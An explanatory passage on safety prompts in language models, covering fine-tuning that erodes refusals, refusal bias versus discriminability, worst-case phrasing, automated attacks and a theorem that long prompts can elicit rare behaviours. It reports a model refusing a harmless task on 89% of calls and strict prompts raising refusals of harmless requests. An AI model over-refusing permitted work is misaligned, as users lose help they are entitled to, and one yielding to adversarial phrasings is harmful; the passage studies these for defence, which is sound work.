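Cheng and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, treated prompting as a way to align a model, and companies also use it for safety. A *safety prompt* is a standing instruction to be helpful but avoid harm. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, examined what happens to a model's refusals when a developer trains it further on harmless data. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics and then sent it 400 harmful requests. A judge model rated each answer, and only the most harmful rating counted. These are the results in per cent:

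| Template in training | Template in use | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No further training | With safety prompt | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Plain | With safety prompt | 30.0 | 1.1 |

Training on mathematics made the model less safe, although the data contained nothing harmful. Most developers would use the same template in training and afterwards, but the harm was greatest when the safety prompt was present both times. Lyu and colleagues recommend training without the safety prompt and adding it only when the model is deployed. That cut harmful answers to 1.1%, but lowered the mathematics score by about three points.

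They explain that further training can make a model more likely to comply in general, and that this tendency is strongest when prompts match the format of the training data. Adding a safety prompt that was absent from training changes that format, which would make the tendency weaker. The prompt repairs the model's behavior without changing its weights. With the same weights, the model trained with the plain template gave harmful answers to between 1.1% and 34.1% of the requests, depending on which of five templates it received.

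These are old models, but a prompt's form still affects whether newer ones answer. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused one harmless decision task on 89% of calls when a gamble came before a sure option and on 1% when the order was reversed.

A lower rate of harmful answers may also overstate what a safety prompt does. The prompt could make the model readier to refuse requests overall (its *bias*) without making it much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (its *discriminability*). *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly change bias.

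Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, gives a way to measure the difference:

discriminability = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, so its discriminability is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. If a stricter prompt raises refusals of harmful requests to 95% and discriminability stays at 1.68, the model also refuses about 48% of harmless requests. On a test with only harmful requests, this would look like a large improvement in safety.

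Companies use prompts to adjust behaviour that training has not settled. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared leaked system prompts from two versions of Claude. The newer prompt includes an instruction to avoid the word "honestly", which Breunig calls a hot fix, a quick patch for a fault found late. Across versions of Claude Opus, such rules tend to disappear once training has dealt with the habit, and some return when the habit does. The newer prompt also forbids Claude to tell anyone that self-harm works or helps. Breunig assumes that Anthropic trains for this as well, so the prompt would be a second layer of protection.

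### The best prompt and the worst phrasing

A prompt optimiser and a safety engineer want different things from the same test. For a prompt p and a phrasing x of a request, the optimiser looks for

the p that maximises the average of score(p, x) over all x

while safety requires

the p that maximises the lowest score(p, x) over all x

Suppose that, with prompt A, a model behaves well in 99 of 100 phrasings of a request and badly every time in the other one. With prompt B, it behaves badly 3% of the time in every phrasing. Prompt A has the better average, at 99% against 97%, so selecting on the average would favour it. But a user who finds the bad phrasing can make the model behave badly every time with A, and only 3% of the time with B. Prompt B is still not safe against repeated attempts, because a user who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of getting bad behaviour at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

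For ordinary work, average performance across phrasings is usually the right measure, because users don't search for the phrasing that makes their own request fail. For harmful requests, the worst case matters more, because some users will search for a phrasing that gets past the model's safeguards. Reliable@k is closer to a worst-case measure, since it requires a model to pass all of several versions of a request, but nobody chose those versions to defeat the model. Even if a model passes 300 randomly chosen requests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), and that limit holds only for requests like those in the test.

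In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the model gave harmful answers to 1.1% of ordinary harmful requests when used with the recommended combination of templates. Under an automated attack, the rate was 15%, compared with 2% for the original chat model with the same safety prompt. The repair restored nearly all of the lost safety on direct requests but much less of it under attack.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its framework, that some prompt can trigger any behaviour a model has a nonzero probability of showing, and that the chance of triggering it rises with the length of the prompt. Alignment that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore unsafe against a determined user.

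The proof treats the model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved source and a badly behaved one. It also assumes that their text differs enough, on average, for each additional sentence to help tell them apart. A prompt then works like evidence about which source is writing:

odds of the bad source after n sentences = original odds × rⁿ

where r is how many times more likely each sentence is to come from the bad source. If that source starts with a weight of 0.1% and r is 2, its share is about 51% after ten sentences and 97% after fifteen. A safety prompt pushes the odds the other way, but only by a fixed amount. If it divides them by 1,000, about ten more sentences cancel it.

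A real model may not behave like such a mixture. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that anyone could find it. It would not apply if training had completely removed the behaviour, but that is hard to achieve because language models normally give every possible token some probability.

The same argument applies to good behaviour. If enough text can bring out almost any behaviour in the mixture, one successful prompt is weak evidence of what the model does by default. We would learn more about how firmly the model follows the instruction by measuring how short that prompt can be and how many other phrasings work equally well.

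The theorem concerns only what the model writes. It does not limit separate software that checks an output before anyone receives it, or that refuses to make a payment without valid authorisation. Such software applies the same rules even if a user's phrasing changes what the model requests from it.
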